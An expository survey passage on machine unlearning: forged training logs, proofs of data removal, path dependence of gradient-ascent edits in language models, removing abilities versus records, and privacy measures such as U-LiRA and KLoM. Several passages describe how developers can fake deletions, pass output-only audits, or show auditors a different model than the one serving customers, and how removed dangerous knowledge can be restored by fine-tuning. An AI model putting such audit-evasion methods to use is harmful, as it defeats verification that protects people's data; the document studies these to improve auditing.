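The (ε, δ) definition is harder to defeat because it fixes the training procedure and compares whole distributions of models. In the example, ordinary retraining on 2, 7 and 9 gives 6, while the forged log gets 8 by using 7 and 9 repeatedly and never using 2. Thudi and colleagues argue that a developer could choose the batches so that the distributions match as well, but the comparison would then be with an unusual training procedure, chosen to imitate the original model. Their definition of a valid log doesn't limit the order or frequency of records, and they leave adding such a limit to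 later work.

Forging does not give retraining an advantage over editing either, because a developer can also forge the log of a retraining run that never took place, as Thudi and colleagues point out. A developer who did retrain still knows that the record is gone, and one who did run a certified edit still knows that its bound holds, but the possibility of forgery makes it harder for either to convince anyone else.

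Defenders of editing can also reply that privacy requires only a bound on what other people can infer. With a small ε, nobody can learn much more about the deleted person from an edited model than from a retrained one. Thudi and colleagues offer some support for this reply, suggesting that if other records could have produced the same model, people may learn little about any particular record from the training run.

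In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that forging is a reason to stop trying to match the retrained model and to guarantee what a model outputs instead. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about that person over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts.

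This reply is convincing where someone has proved a bound with a small ε, but such proofs are still rare for deep networks. A bound also applies only if the developer ran the procedure it describes, so Thudi and colleagues want an audit even for certified methods.

### Proving that a removal took place

Later work suggests that a careful checker could catch most forged logs. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a training step. The conditions are quick to check and held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. The analysis requires an exact match, without even rounding differences. Abdullah X's replays show that exact matches are possible even for billions of weights, but only with the same hardware and software.

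Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured rounding error and allowed for it in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. When they repeated honest training steps for a small digit-reading network on the same graphics card, the weights differed by about 0.00000001, a hundredth of the error in Thudi and colleagues' forged steps. At the usual precision, forging a whole batch left errors at least 10,000 times larger than rounding did. Replacing a single record was sometimes much harder to detect, and with bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the error could be as small as the rounding error.

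Setting the tolerance is difficult too. Suliman and colleagues found that honestly computed steps could differ by 0.000001 between two models of graphics card. A checker who set the tolerance using only the first card would reject an honest developer who had used the second, but allowing for both might let some forgeries through. Records with a high loss were the hardest to replace, because few others have such a steep slope. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" would probably be hard to replace, at least until the network had memorised it.

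In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculated how rare suitable replacements are. Among all possible records, the volume of those whose slope matches a given one to within τ shrinks roughly as

τ^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of features in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression r is 2, so with 12 features a tolerance 100 times stricter makes this bound ten billion times smaller. The same scaling holds for batches. This doesn't contradict Thudi and colleagues, who keep the tolerance fixed and let the batches grow. It does mean that a forger facing a strict checker would need very unusual records, which a statistical test of the data might pick out.

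Many checks examine only the finished model's outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show that a dishonest provider can pass such checks about 97% of the time without changing the model's internal representations. They propose comparing those representations before and after the removal, both for the deleted records and for similar retained ones. Their test rejected more than 99% of faked removals. However, it requires a trusted system to run both models, and it shows only that a model has changed in response to a request, not that it has come close to a retrained one.

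Cryptography can provide evidence about the procedure itself. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its input data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses such proofs for data removal and is designed to resist forging. Thudi and colleagues had warned that proving each step is not enough, because a developer could carry out forged steps correctly and prove having done so. They expect that a proof would also have to restrict where the training data came from.

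Even a sound proof that data was removed might apply to a model that customers never use. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes a server that shows auditors a model without the data but keeps answering customers with the old one. To rule this out, the proof has to cover the model that produces the answers.

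## The case that the retrained model is the wrong target

Supporters of editing and of retraining both want a model like one that never trained on the forget set, but some researchers doubt that this is the right goal. One objection is that a model trained in stages may have no single retrained version for an edit to match. Another is that even a perfectly retrained model may keep the ability the developer wanted to remove.

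### Why the order of training matters

Developers train language models in stages. After pretraining on a large body of text, a model might learn to follow instructions, then learn specialist facts, then learn to refuse dangerous requests. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so changing their order produces a different model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether one editing procedure could bring all these models to the same retrained model. They studied what they call local edits, which use only the slope of the loss on the forget set, as gradient ascent does.

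Suppose again that a model has a single weight, which is its prediction for every record. Each training stage has one record and minimises the squared error on that record plus the squared distance from the weight at the start of the stage, so it moves the weight halfway to the record. Stage A has the record 4 and stage B has the record 12. Starting from 0, training on A and then B moves the weight to 2 and then to 7, while training on B and then A moves it to 6 and then to 5.

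Someone now asks the developer to delete the 12. Retraining on stage A alone gives a weight of 2, whichever order the original training followed. Gradient ascent on the squared error moves the weight away from 12, and with a step size of 0.05, each step increases the distance by 10%. The number of steps that brings the weight closest to 2 therefore depends on where it started. The model that started at 7 comes closest after seven steps, at about 2.3. The model that started at 5 comes closest after four steps, at about 1.8, and by the seventh step it has reached −1.6.

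The difference between the two weights also grows by 10% per step, from 2 at the start to 3.9 after seven steps and 13.5 after twenty. For a linear model with any number of weights, the rule is

Δθₜ = (I + M)^t Δθ₀,

where Δθ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before the edit, Δθₜ is the difference after t steps, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The matrix M is (2η/k)XᵀX, where η is the step size, k is the number of records in the forget set and X holds their features. The labels cancel when one model's update is subtracted from the other's, so they don't appear. In the example M is 0.1, which makes I + M equal to 1.1.

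With many weights, gradient ascent moves the model only in directions that affect its predictions on the forget set. The difference between the two models grows in those directions and stays the same in all the others, so the edit never brings the models together. Yu and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between their predictions on new data eventually grows at least in proportion to

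(1 + ρ)^(2t),

where ρ is the average rate at which M stretches the initial difference, 0.1 in the example. Once the two models are far enough apart, at most one of them can be close to any given retrained model.

Part of this is a general weakness of gradient ascent, which moves the weights far from any target if it runs long enough. After twenty steps, the two weights in the example are about −22 and −35. More seriously, the right time to stop depends on the order of training, which the person doing the edit may not know.

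The argument also depends on there being a single target. A developer could instead treat the order of the stages as part of the training procedure and compare each original model with its own retrained counterpart. Each edited model then has a definite target, but the edit still fails to match it in the long run, because the retrained counterparts stay a fixed distance apart while the edited models keep getting farther from each other.

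### Path dependence in language models

Yu and colleagues then tested five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on instructions, on facts about invented authors, on school mathematics and on refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three stages in the order listed, which gave four versions of each model. They then tried to remove the refusal data with gradient ascent and with two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO, which change the model less once a response has become unlikely.

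After one pass over the refusal data, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by very different amounts in the four versions. With gradient ascent, the largest Qwen model lost 22.5 percentage points in one version and gained 5.9 in another. The largest Llama model gained in all four, by 12 points in one and 36 in another. Across the five models, the gap between the best and worst versions ranged from 12 to 57 points.

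Recently learned data were harder to remove. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the edit weakened the refusals least when the model had learned them last. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of a refusal, averaged over various wordings, by 7.9 when the model had learned the refusals first and by only 0.2 when it had learned them last. Some versions of the Llama models made almost identical predictions before the edit but diverged within a few steps, so the edit's outcome could not be inferred from those predictions.

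The order of training also affected whether removing one answer weakened its paraphrase. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts. Yu and colleagues then used gradient ascent to suppress one of the compliant wordings. The other wording also became less likely, but only in the two orders in which the model had learned the targeted wording first. In the other four orders, the model became less likely to give the targeted answer but kept its paraphrase.

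Yu and colleagues didn't retrain any of the models without the refusals, although the fixed order of the other three stages is an obvious reference. Their experiments therefore show that the edited models differ from one another, but not how far each is from a retrained model. They also ran most combinations only once. When they repeated the tests on the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds, runs with the same order of training also diverged as the edit continued.

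### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't apply to edits that use the retain set, to training that prepares for later removal, or to certified procedures that assume more access to the model or its data. These exclusions cover most of the best-supported methods, including the Newton step, noisy fine-tuning, datamodel matching and SISA.

In the one-weight example, a developer who had kept the 4 could run ordinary gradient descent on the loss from stage A, starting from either original model. With the same step size of 0.05, each step would cut the weight's distance from 2 by a fifth. After twenty steps, both weights would be within 0.06 of the retrained one. Yu and colleagues doubt that this approach suits large language models, because an edit tends to need more retained data when the data is more varied.

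Yu and colleagues' theorem complements the earlier result of Radić and colleagues, in which the same model needs different targets depending on its training data. Radić and colleagues' result covers every method that has only the model and the forget set, including gradient ascent. They prove that for hard-margin support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, no such method can guarantee any fixed ε for all datasets and requests while keeping the model useful.

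A model may have to memorise a lot to avoid the problem. For example, a classifier that labels every number above a threshold as positive needs to store only the threshold. To support the deletion of any m records, it would have to store on the order of m times as much information about its training data.

Both results are limits on edits that have too little information, and neither shows that the retrained model is meaningless. A developer still has to choose the order of the stages, how to group records into batches and, after many deletions, which retrained model to compare with.

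### Removing records or removing an ability

An edited model might match the retrained model exactly and still do what the removal was meant to prevent. Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trace this to researchers using "unlearning" for two different goals. They propose the name "untraining" for removing the effect of particular training records, S, where the reference is a model retrained without S. They keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept of which S contains examples. The reference is then a model retrained without S^full, the set of all training records that show the behaviour.

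In the earlier shapes example, untraining the two circles and the star leaves the model able to recognise circles. Unlearning circles and stars should leave it no better at recognising either shape than a model that never trained on them.

Yoon and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for removing particular records, and would call the removal of a behaviour suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the method. The two goals suit different requests. Someone who withdraws from a medical study wants their own records gone, and doesn't mind if the model can still recognise the disease. A developer who finds instructions for making a pathogen in the training data wants the model to be unable to help anyone make it, whichever documents it learned from.

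The two goals can require very different changes to the same model. A model trained with strong differential privacy barely depends on any one record, so untraining a single record requires no change, but removing the concept that the record illustrates could still require a large one. The goals also need different tests. Membership inference, which guesses from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data, can help check whether an edit removed particular records. It can't show that a dangerous ability is gone, because the model may also have learned it from records outside the forget set.

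With poisoned data, the right goal depends on how much of the poison the developer has found. If the forget set contains all of it, untraining and unlearning are the same. If some remains undiscovered, a model retrained without the forget set will still learn from that poison. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data.

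### Inferring deleted facts

A model retrained without the documents that state a dangerous fact may still work the fact out from the documents that remain. For *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the distances and directions between known cities and places with meaningless names such as "City 50337". One record gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No record identified the place, and the known cities in the training data were all at least 2,000 km from it.

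Each distance puts City 50337 on a circle around a known city, and a few such circles cross at a single point. The model combined about 5,000 of these distance records with the geography it had already learned, and could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

Suppose the training data had also included one document stating that City 50337 is Paris, and that this fact was dangerous. If a developer deleted the document and retrained, the new model could still name Paris from the distances. A perfectly edited model would have the same ability. To remove it, the developer would have to delete the distances too, although each is harmless by itself.

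A location is much easier to reconstruct than a laboratory procedure, and the models in the experiments often failed, particularly the smaller ones on more complex patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so the problem may grow as models improve. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar ability in the later GPT-4o. After they trained it on descriptions of invented chatbots, without any sample conversations, it could identify at least one of the chatbots from examples of that chatbot's replies.

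Often no inference is necessary, because copies of the deleted text remain elsewhere. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Exact matches of five words or more covered 94.2% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. They also found the lyrics in unlikely places on the web, such as a Python file and a sandwich review. Deleting the official lyrics before retraining would leave most of these copies in the data.

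Jha and colleagues tried using text search to collect the forget sets. For each of six language models, they chose 50 songs and books that the model could partly reproduce, searched for matching text and edited the model with SimNPO. When they searched pretraining data, the edits reduced the number of passages the models could reproduce by an average of 21.4% for the chosen works and 23.4% for works the models were supposed to keep, which is no better than damaging the models indiscriminately.

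Deleting whole documents is also a crude way to remove an ability. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models can learn abilities from short stretches of text within documents. A developer who deletes only whole documents will either leave some of these stretches in or delete a lot of harmless text with them.

Removing enough documents can still work. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models lacked the targeted knowledge, further training did not easily restore it in tests, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so a model with a search tool might look up what the developer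 had removed.

### Going further than retraining

If the aim is to remove an ability, a model retrained without the relevant documents may not be the best result available. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. For some models, they also took one step of gradient ascent on part of the removed text after every 50 steps of ordinary training.

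They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) after filtering alone, 0.15 million if the filtered model was also edited after training, and 2.09 million if gradient ascent was used during training. Gradient ascent hardly affected the prediction of general text, but it damaged knowledge of biology more than filtering alone did. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the pretraining text, so a determined attacker could still restore the ability with little fine-tuning.

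This method would be a poor response to a deletion request. It trains the model on the removed documents, though in reverse, so the model's weights depend on them, unlike a retrained model's. That dependence may be acceptable for text about weapons, where the developer cares about what the model can do, but it would defeat the purpose of deleting someone's medical records.

### What the records contributed

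Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may repeat the deleted information from other sources, or invent answers because its training data no longer includes the evidence for the correct ones. They argue that both are normal consequences of removing records. If the information also appears in data that the developer is allowed to use, a correctly edited model should be able to give it. A developer who still wants to prevent the model from giving it is choosing a policy about the model's outputs.

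The training data doesn't determine what such a policy should cover. A request to make a model forget Stephen King might refer to the facts of his life, quotations from his novels or other people's discussion of the films based on them. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition still uses retraining as the reference for removing a concept, but someone has to decide which records belong in S^full. For City 50337, S^full would have to include thousands of harmless distances. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no natural set of records to leave out for a skill as general as detecting edges in images. In such cases a developer has to specify what the model should be unable to do and test for that directly.

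Those tests don't measure how much of an ability came from a particular set of records, which requires a comparison with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model, without permission. If the original model solves 70% of new problems and a model retrained without that data solves 55%, the data contributed 15 percentage points. An edit that made the model refuse every question in the forget set but still solve 70% of new problems would leave the developer with the whole benefit of the data. An edit that reduced the score to 30% would also destroy skills learned from legitimate sources. Without the retrained model's 55%, nobody would know that the first edit had removed too little and the second too much.

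## Which measure of the gap to trust

The (ε, δ) definition covers every property a model might have, and nobody can check them all in a model with millions of weights. Researchers therefore use simpler measures of the gap between edited and retrained models, and the same edit can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. The strongest measures compare hundreds of edited models with hundreds of retrained ones, one record at a time, while the weakest compare a single model of each kind or average over many records.

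### Distance between weights

The most direct measure is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights:

distance = √(sum over all weights of (edited weight − retrained weight)²).

The distance between the edited and retrained models' weights is useful for convex models, because Sekhari and colleagues' certificates start from a bound on it. For deep networks, it is a poor measure of how differently the two models behave. Suppose a small network computes 2 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, −x) with two hidden units. One has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the other has weights of −1 and 5. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (1, 2, −1, 5) to (−1, 5, 1, 2), a distance of about 5.1, but the network still gives the same output for every x.

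Randomness in training also affects the weights, so two retrained models may be far apart. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that it isn't obvious how small a distance an edit should aim for. Even a small distance doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is gone, since a weight of 0.001 in Guo and colleagues' linear model can reveal the deleted data. Comparing whole distributions of weights would account for the randomness, but it requires many models, so most researchers compare outputs.

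### Gaps between averages

The accuracy gap is arguably the most common measure in the field, according to Triantafillou and colleagues in their 2024 report on the NeurIPS competition:

accuracy gap = |edited model's accuracy on the forget set − retrained model's accuracy on the forget set|.

The average gap is the mean of the differences between the edited and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and test data. An edited model that is 9 percentage points off on the forget set but matches the retrained model on the other two has an average gap of only 3 points.

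A more serious flaw in comparing averages is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a retrained model gives the correct label a confidence of 0.9 for one deleted record and 0.3 for another, while the edited model gives 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Both models have an average confidence of 0.6, so the gap is zero. If a confidence above 0.5 counts as a correct answer, each model gets one record right, and the accuracy gap is zero too. But the edited model is off by 0.6 on each record. This could happen if the first record were a circle and the second were the star, and the edit damaged the model's ability to recognize circles but left its memory of the star intact.

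### One attacker for every record

In a membership inference test of an edit, an attacker tries to tell deleted records from records the model never trained on. A retrained model learned from neither kind, so if the edited model matches it and the two kinds are otherwise alike, the attacker can only guess.

A population attack applies one rule to every record. Hayes and colleagues tried several and got the best results from one designed by Kurmanji and colleagues. It takes the edited model's outputs on half of the forget set and on as many unseen records, trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups, and tries the classifier on the other half. The score is

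attack accuracy = (deleted records labelled deleted + unseen records labelled unseen) / all records tested.

An attack with 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. But people who ask for deletion may have unusual data, and an attacker could then pick out their records even if the model was retrained without them. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore ran a population attack on both edited and retrained models and took the difference in accuracy. Even with 500 models of each kind, the results varied too much to establish how well this measure agreed with their own.

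Population attacks also work poorly on the two records above. Suppose unseen easy records have a confidence of 0.9 and unseen hard ones 0.3, while the deleted easy record has 0.3 and the deleted hard one 0.9. No rule based on confidence alone can separate the deleted records from the unseen ones, so the attack scores 50% and the edit appears perfect. An attacker who knew what confidence to expect for each record would be right every time.

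### A separate attacker for each record

Hayes and colleagues recommend U-LiRA, a test that uses a separate attacker for each record. They adapted it from LiRA, a strong membership attack on ordinary models.

1. Train many models on random parts of the data, and edit each one to remove a random forget set.
2. For a given record, collect the confidence in its correct label from models that trained on it and then removed it, and from models that never trained on it.
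3. Convert each confidence p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and fit a bell curve to each group.
4. Find the height of both curves at the value that the model under attack gives for this record.

If the heights are h_deleted and h_unseen, the attacker's estimate is

probability that the record was deleted = h_deleted / (h_deleted + h_unseen).

Suppose the converted values centre on 3 (a confidence of about 0.95) for models edited to remove the record and on 1 (about 0.73) for models never trained on it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. At a value of 3, the first curve is at its peak and the second is at 14% of its peak height. If a model gives the record a value of 3, the attacker is therefore 88% sure that the model was once trained on it.

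Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They edited each classifier 40 times, each time removing a different random set of 200 pictures from one class, which gave 10,240 edited models. They used half of these to produce the curves, with 128 models in each group for every picture, and attacked the other half.

Before any editing, the population attack and U-LiRA were each more than 78% accurate. SCRUB and a method that favours sparse networks reduced the population attack's accuracy to below 55%, which looks close to guessing (50%). U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. If the population attack scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. The edits removed much of the evidence, but considerably less than the population attack suggested. Both attacks ranked the methods in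 a similar order, so an attack that needs little compute may be enough to choose between two methods, even though it can't show how private either one is.

The average also hid large differences between pictures. Every method left some of the deleted pictures easier to identify than before the edit.

Hayes and colleagues found the same problem in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples of instructions and 300 records of their own: 100 random strings, 100 private facts such as a person's salary, and 100 false answers to simple questions. They then tried to remove one group at a time. On the private facts and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%. On the random strings, fine-tuning on the other data worked best after two passes, but by the tenth pass the attack was as accurate as before the edit, because the edit had raised the strings'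 loss so high that they were easy to pick out.

The researchers also tried to stop the overshooting by dropping each string from the edit once the model's loss on it was as high as in models that had never seen it. This helped only a little, because editing the remaining strings kept raising the loss on the dropped ones. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

### Harm to the retained records

A measure that covers only the forget set can't detect a loss of privacy for the people whose data stays in the training set. Hayes and colleagues attacked pictures that had stayed in the training set and found that NegGrad+ had made nearly 70% of them easier to identify as training data. SCRUB and the sparse method had done so for more than half. This is probably because these methods continue training on the retain set and so fit it even more closely.

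Retraining a model without some of its data may also make the remaining data easier to recognise as training data. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran a population attack on image classifiers before and after such retraining. The share of retained pictures that the attack recognised as training data rose from 80% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 83% on TinyImageNet. These figures cover only retained pictures, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more pictures of every kind as training data. But they suggest that retraining might also have caused some of the change that Hayes and colleagues found when they compared an edited model with the original, so it is fairer to compare the edited model with a retrained one.

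Fu and colleagues also built an attack that uses the model's outputs from before and after the removal. On TinyImageNet, it sorted pictures into deleted, retained and unseen with a score of 95.6%, even though the removal method, SISA, is exact and leaves no gap to measure. The attack works because the old and new models give different answers on the deleted pictures, and anyone who saved the old answers can compare them with the new ones. A perfect score on any gap measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the deletion stays secret.

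### Estimated ε and the NeurIPS competition

None of the measures so far gives a value for ε. Triantafillou and colleagues estimate one from an attacker's error rates. In their version, the attacker sees a model's output for a deleted record and has to decide whether the model is edited or retrained. Let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of retrained models that the attacker labels as edited, and FNR, the false-negative rate, the share of edited models that pass as retrained. The estimate is

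ε̂ = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }.

With δ = 0, a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a false-negative rate of 0.20, the first term is ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.50, and the second is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08. The estimate of ε is the larger term, 2.08. This attacker flags 80% of edited models and 10% of retrained ones, a ratio of eight. When δ = 0, the (ε, δ) definition allows a ratio of at most e^ε, so ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.08.

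The estimate is a lower bound, because a better attacker might achieve a larger factor. A high value is therefore good evidence that an edit fell short, but a low value may only mean that the attacks were weak.

For the competition, the organisers trained a network to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and each person's photographs were either all in it or all outside it. The 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions and had to write their code without access to the photographs or to details of the attacks. The organisers ran each submission 512 times and compared the 512 edited models with 512 retrained ones.

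For every deleted photograph, the organisers recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. They tried many ways of separating the edited models' values from the retrained models' values, using either one cutoff or a pair, and kept the largest ε̂. Pairs help when one set of values is bunched in the middle of the other, since no single cutoff separates them well. Each photograph's score halved for every full 0.5 of ε̂, so an ε̂ of 2.08 gave a sixteenth of the score for an ε̂ below 0.5. The organisers averaged these scores over all the deleted photographs to get the closeness score, F, and multiplied it by two accuracy ratios, one for the retain set and one for test data.

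After the competition, the organisers compared seven leading entries with older methods, this time using 1,024 models from each distribution. Several entries beat SCRUB, NegGrad+ and the other older methods. The entries had an advantage because their designers had worked to improve this score, although the organisers also tuned the older methods for it. Most of the leading entries first damaged the model by resetting some weights or adding noise, then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry with the highest F reset 99% of the weights in the main layers, which makes it more like a short retraining than an edit. The accuracy terms also reduced its score more than any other entry's.

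The accuracy gap is a poor proxy for F, because methods in the comparison with similar accuracy gaps had very different values of F. Plain fine-tuning did badly on both measures, with the lowest F of all and 93.6% accuracy on the forget set, against 85.6% for retrained models. A small accuracy gap is therefore only weak evidence of a high F, though a large gap is still a useful warning.

F also has flaws. It is an average, so it can hide the fact that some photographs had an ε̂ close to the maximum with all twelve methods tested. The photographs that were hardest to remove often differed between the two methods with the highest F. The number of models also limits how large a finite ε̂ can be. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, which puts the limit at about 6.2.

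The organisers set ε̂ to infinity when an attack separated edited from retrained models perfectly, but they discarded any cutoff at which only one of the two error rates was zero, because they assumed they had too few models to measure that rate. They would therefore have discarded a cutoff that identified a third of the edited models and never flagged a retrained one.

To save computation, the organisers started all 512 runs of each entry from the same original model. Their later tests showed that this underrated one of the leading entries, whose method added no random noise. The rankings from the more thorough set-ups matched one another.

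A high score on one dataset may not carry over to others. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on five image datasets, with two types of network and ten random starting points, for a total of more than 100,000 edited models. Its searches covered 300 combinations of settings. The competition's best method was less reliable on other datasets and networks, but two other leading entries, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, did well throughout and held up against U-LiRA.

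Fine-tuning was also a reliable baseline once Cadet and colleagues chose good settings for it. The competition's version used fixed settings and a single pass over the retain set, so its settings may have caused part of its poor result. Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA only on methods that had already passed a population attack. This is a sensible way to use a weak test, because it rules out some bad edits with little compute, although passing it doesn't show that an edit worked.

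### Comparing outputs without an attacker

KLoM, the measure that Georgiev and colleagues used to test datamodel matching, needs no attacker. For each record they calculate every model's margin, roughly how far the correct class's score is ahead of the other scores, and sort the margins into 20 bins. If pᵢ is the share of retrained models in bin i and qᵢ is the share of edited models, then

KLoM = sum over bins of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

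Suppose the retrained models are split evenly between two bins, while 90% of the edited models are in the first and 10% in the second. KLoM is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. An empty bin would make the formula divide by zero, so Georgiev and colleagues give it a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12.

KLoM can detect a ruined model that passes U-LiRA. Suppose an edit leaves a network that gives every record a margin of 7. U-LiRA's attacker has to tell deleted records from unseen ones using the edited model's margins. Since edited models give deleted records a margin of 7, the attacker labels every record as deleted. It is right only about the deleted ones, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as for a perfect edit. KLoM gives a large gap because it compares the constant 7 with the margins of retrained models, which vary between records and between runs.

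Georgiev and colleagues made the steps of gradient ascent too large on CIFAR-10, which brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% while the model's accuracy on new pictures fell by 20%. A U-LiRA score therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

Even KLoM can mislead if researchers compute it only on the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues report that, for one of the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, the gradient ascent settings with the best forget-set KLoM produced models with an accuracy of 10.9%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Their main comparison avoids this problem by computing KLoM on deleted, retained and new pictures, and by reporting scores near the bad end of each group as well as the average.

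KLoM needs far fewer edited models than U-LiRA, about 100 instead of about 2,000, and doesn't assume that the values follow a bell curve. But it sorts the values into bins, so it misses differences within a bin, and small samples add noise. If one of 100 retrained models lands in a bin with no edited models, that alone adds about 0.07 to the score. Two groups of retrained models would therefore seldom score exactly zero against each other, so their score is a better benchmark for an edit than zero.

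KLoM is also a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose all the retrained models and 95% of the edited ones fall in one bin, and the other 5% of edited models give a margin that retraining never produces. Anyone who saw such a margin would know that the model had been edited, and under the (ε, δ) definition δ would have to be at least 0.05, which is very high. Yet KLoM would be only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The competition's ε̂ would also miss this failure, because the cutoff that reveals it never flags a retrained model, and the competition discards such cutoffs.

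KLoM on all three groups of records is probably the most trustworthy of these measures for judging whether an edited classifier behaves like a retrained one. Estimated ε is more relevant to a privacy claim because it measures what an attacker can achieve. A claim that failures are extremely rare still needs a proof, because a few hundred models are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

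### Evaluation since 2024

Since 2024, researchers have had per-record tests, large benchmarks and evidence that population attacks make an edited model look closer to a retrained one than it is. Newer attacks also have a wider scope. Fu and colleagues describe RULI, a per-record attack that measures both removal quality and privacy risk, and their own attack covers the retain set. But *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) still describes accuracy and membership attacks on the model's outputs as the usual tests for classifiers.

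Tran and Woo object that outputs can look right while the weights still hold knowledge of the deleted data. They propose training the edited model on the forget set again and adding up its errors along the way:

relearning delay = sum over steps t of (error on the forget set after t steps − lowest error that training on it can reach).

If the lowest error is zero and an edited model's error falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then to 0, its delay is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If a retrained model's error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then to 0.2 and then to 0, its delay is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5. The edited model relearns faster, which suggests it kept something useful.

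The delay measures the gap to retraining only if someone compares it with the retrained model's delay. A retrained model that can already recognise the deleted circles would have a delay near zero, and so should a good edit. If the aim is to match retraining, a delay of 5 would therefore be further off than 0.8. Tran and Woo instead treat a longer delay as better and design their edit to maximise it.

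### Real deletions that tests miss

All these tests assume that an evaluator can detect the effect of a successful removal. Luo, Yin and colleagues checked this assumption on retrained models in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026). They trained 502 models on photographs of pets and aircraft, leaving out one photograph at a time, and ran a membership attack set to wrongly report a deletion for at most 5% of the models that had kept the photograph. The attack missed many of the deletions, although all of them were genuine.

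Some deletions became detectable when the evaluator looked at more of the network's internal values. For one photograph of an English cocker spaniel, the evaluator could not detect the deletion from the 36 directions that the pet classifier's last layer uses, but could from 256. The deletion of an American bulldog photograph stayed undetected however many directions the evaluator used. About 8% of the photographs were like the spaniel's, with deletions detectable only with more directions. Some of these detections could be due to chance, because each photograph had only one retrained model, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag a few photographs even if nothing has changed.

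A test that misses a deletion isn't always a bad test. If the deleted photograph resembled many others in the training data, removing it may have barely changed the model. So when a test finds no change after an edit, the edit may have failed, or it may have removed a record whose effect was too small for that test to detect.

Luo and colleagues then built a simple task to show what a test needs. A small network learns to produce colour and shape pairs from training data that contain each of the 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes once. A network retrained without the red circle produces the other 255 pairs about equally often and hardly ever produces a red circle. The evaluator draws 1,020 pairs from the network and must decide whether a particular pair is missing. A test covers a pair if it detects at least 90% of that pair's deletions and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the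 time when any other pair is missing.

Tests that counted colours and shapes separately covered none of the 256 pairs. Without the red circle, a sample contains about 60 red items instead of 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The red count would also fall by the same amount if the red triangle were missing instead. Tests that counted each pair covered all 256, using the same samples. A pair that is still in the training data appears four times in an average sample and is absent from only 1.8% of samples, so its absence is strong evidence that it is no longer in the training data.

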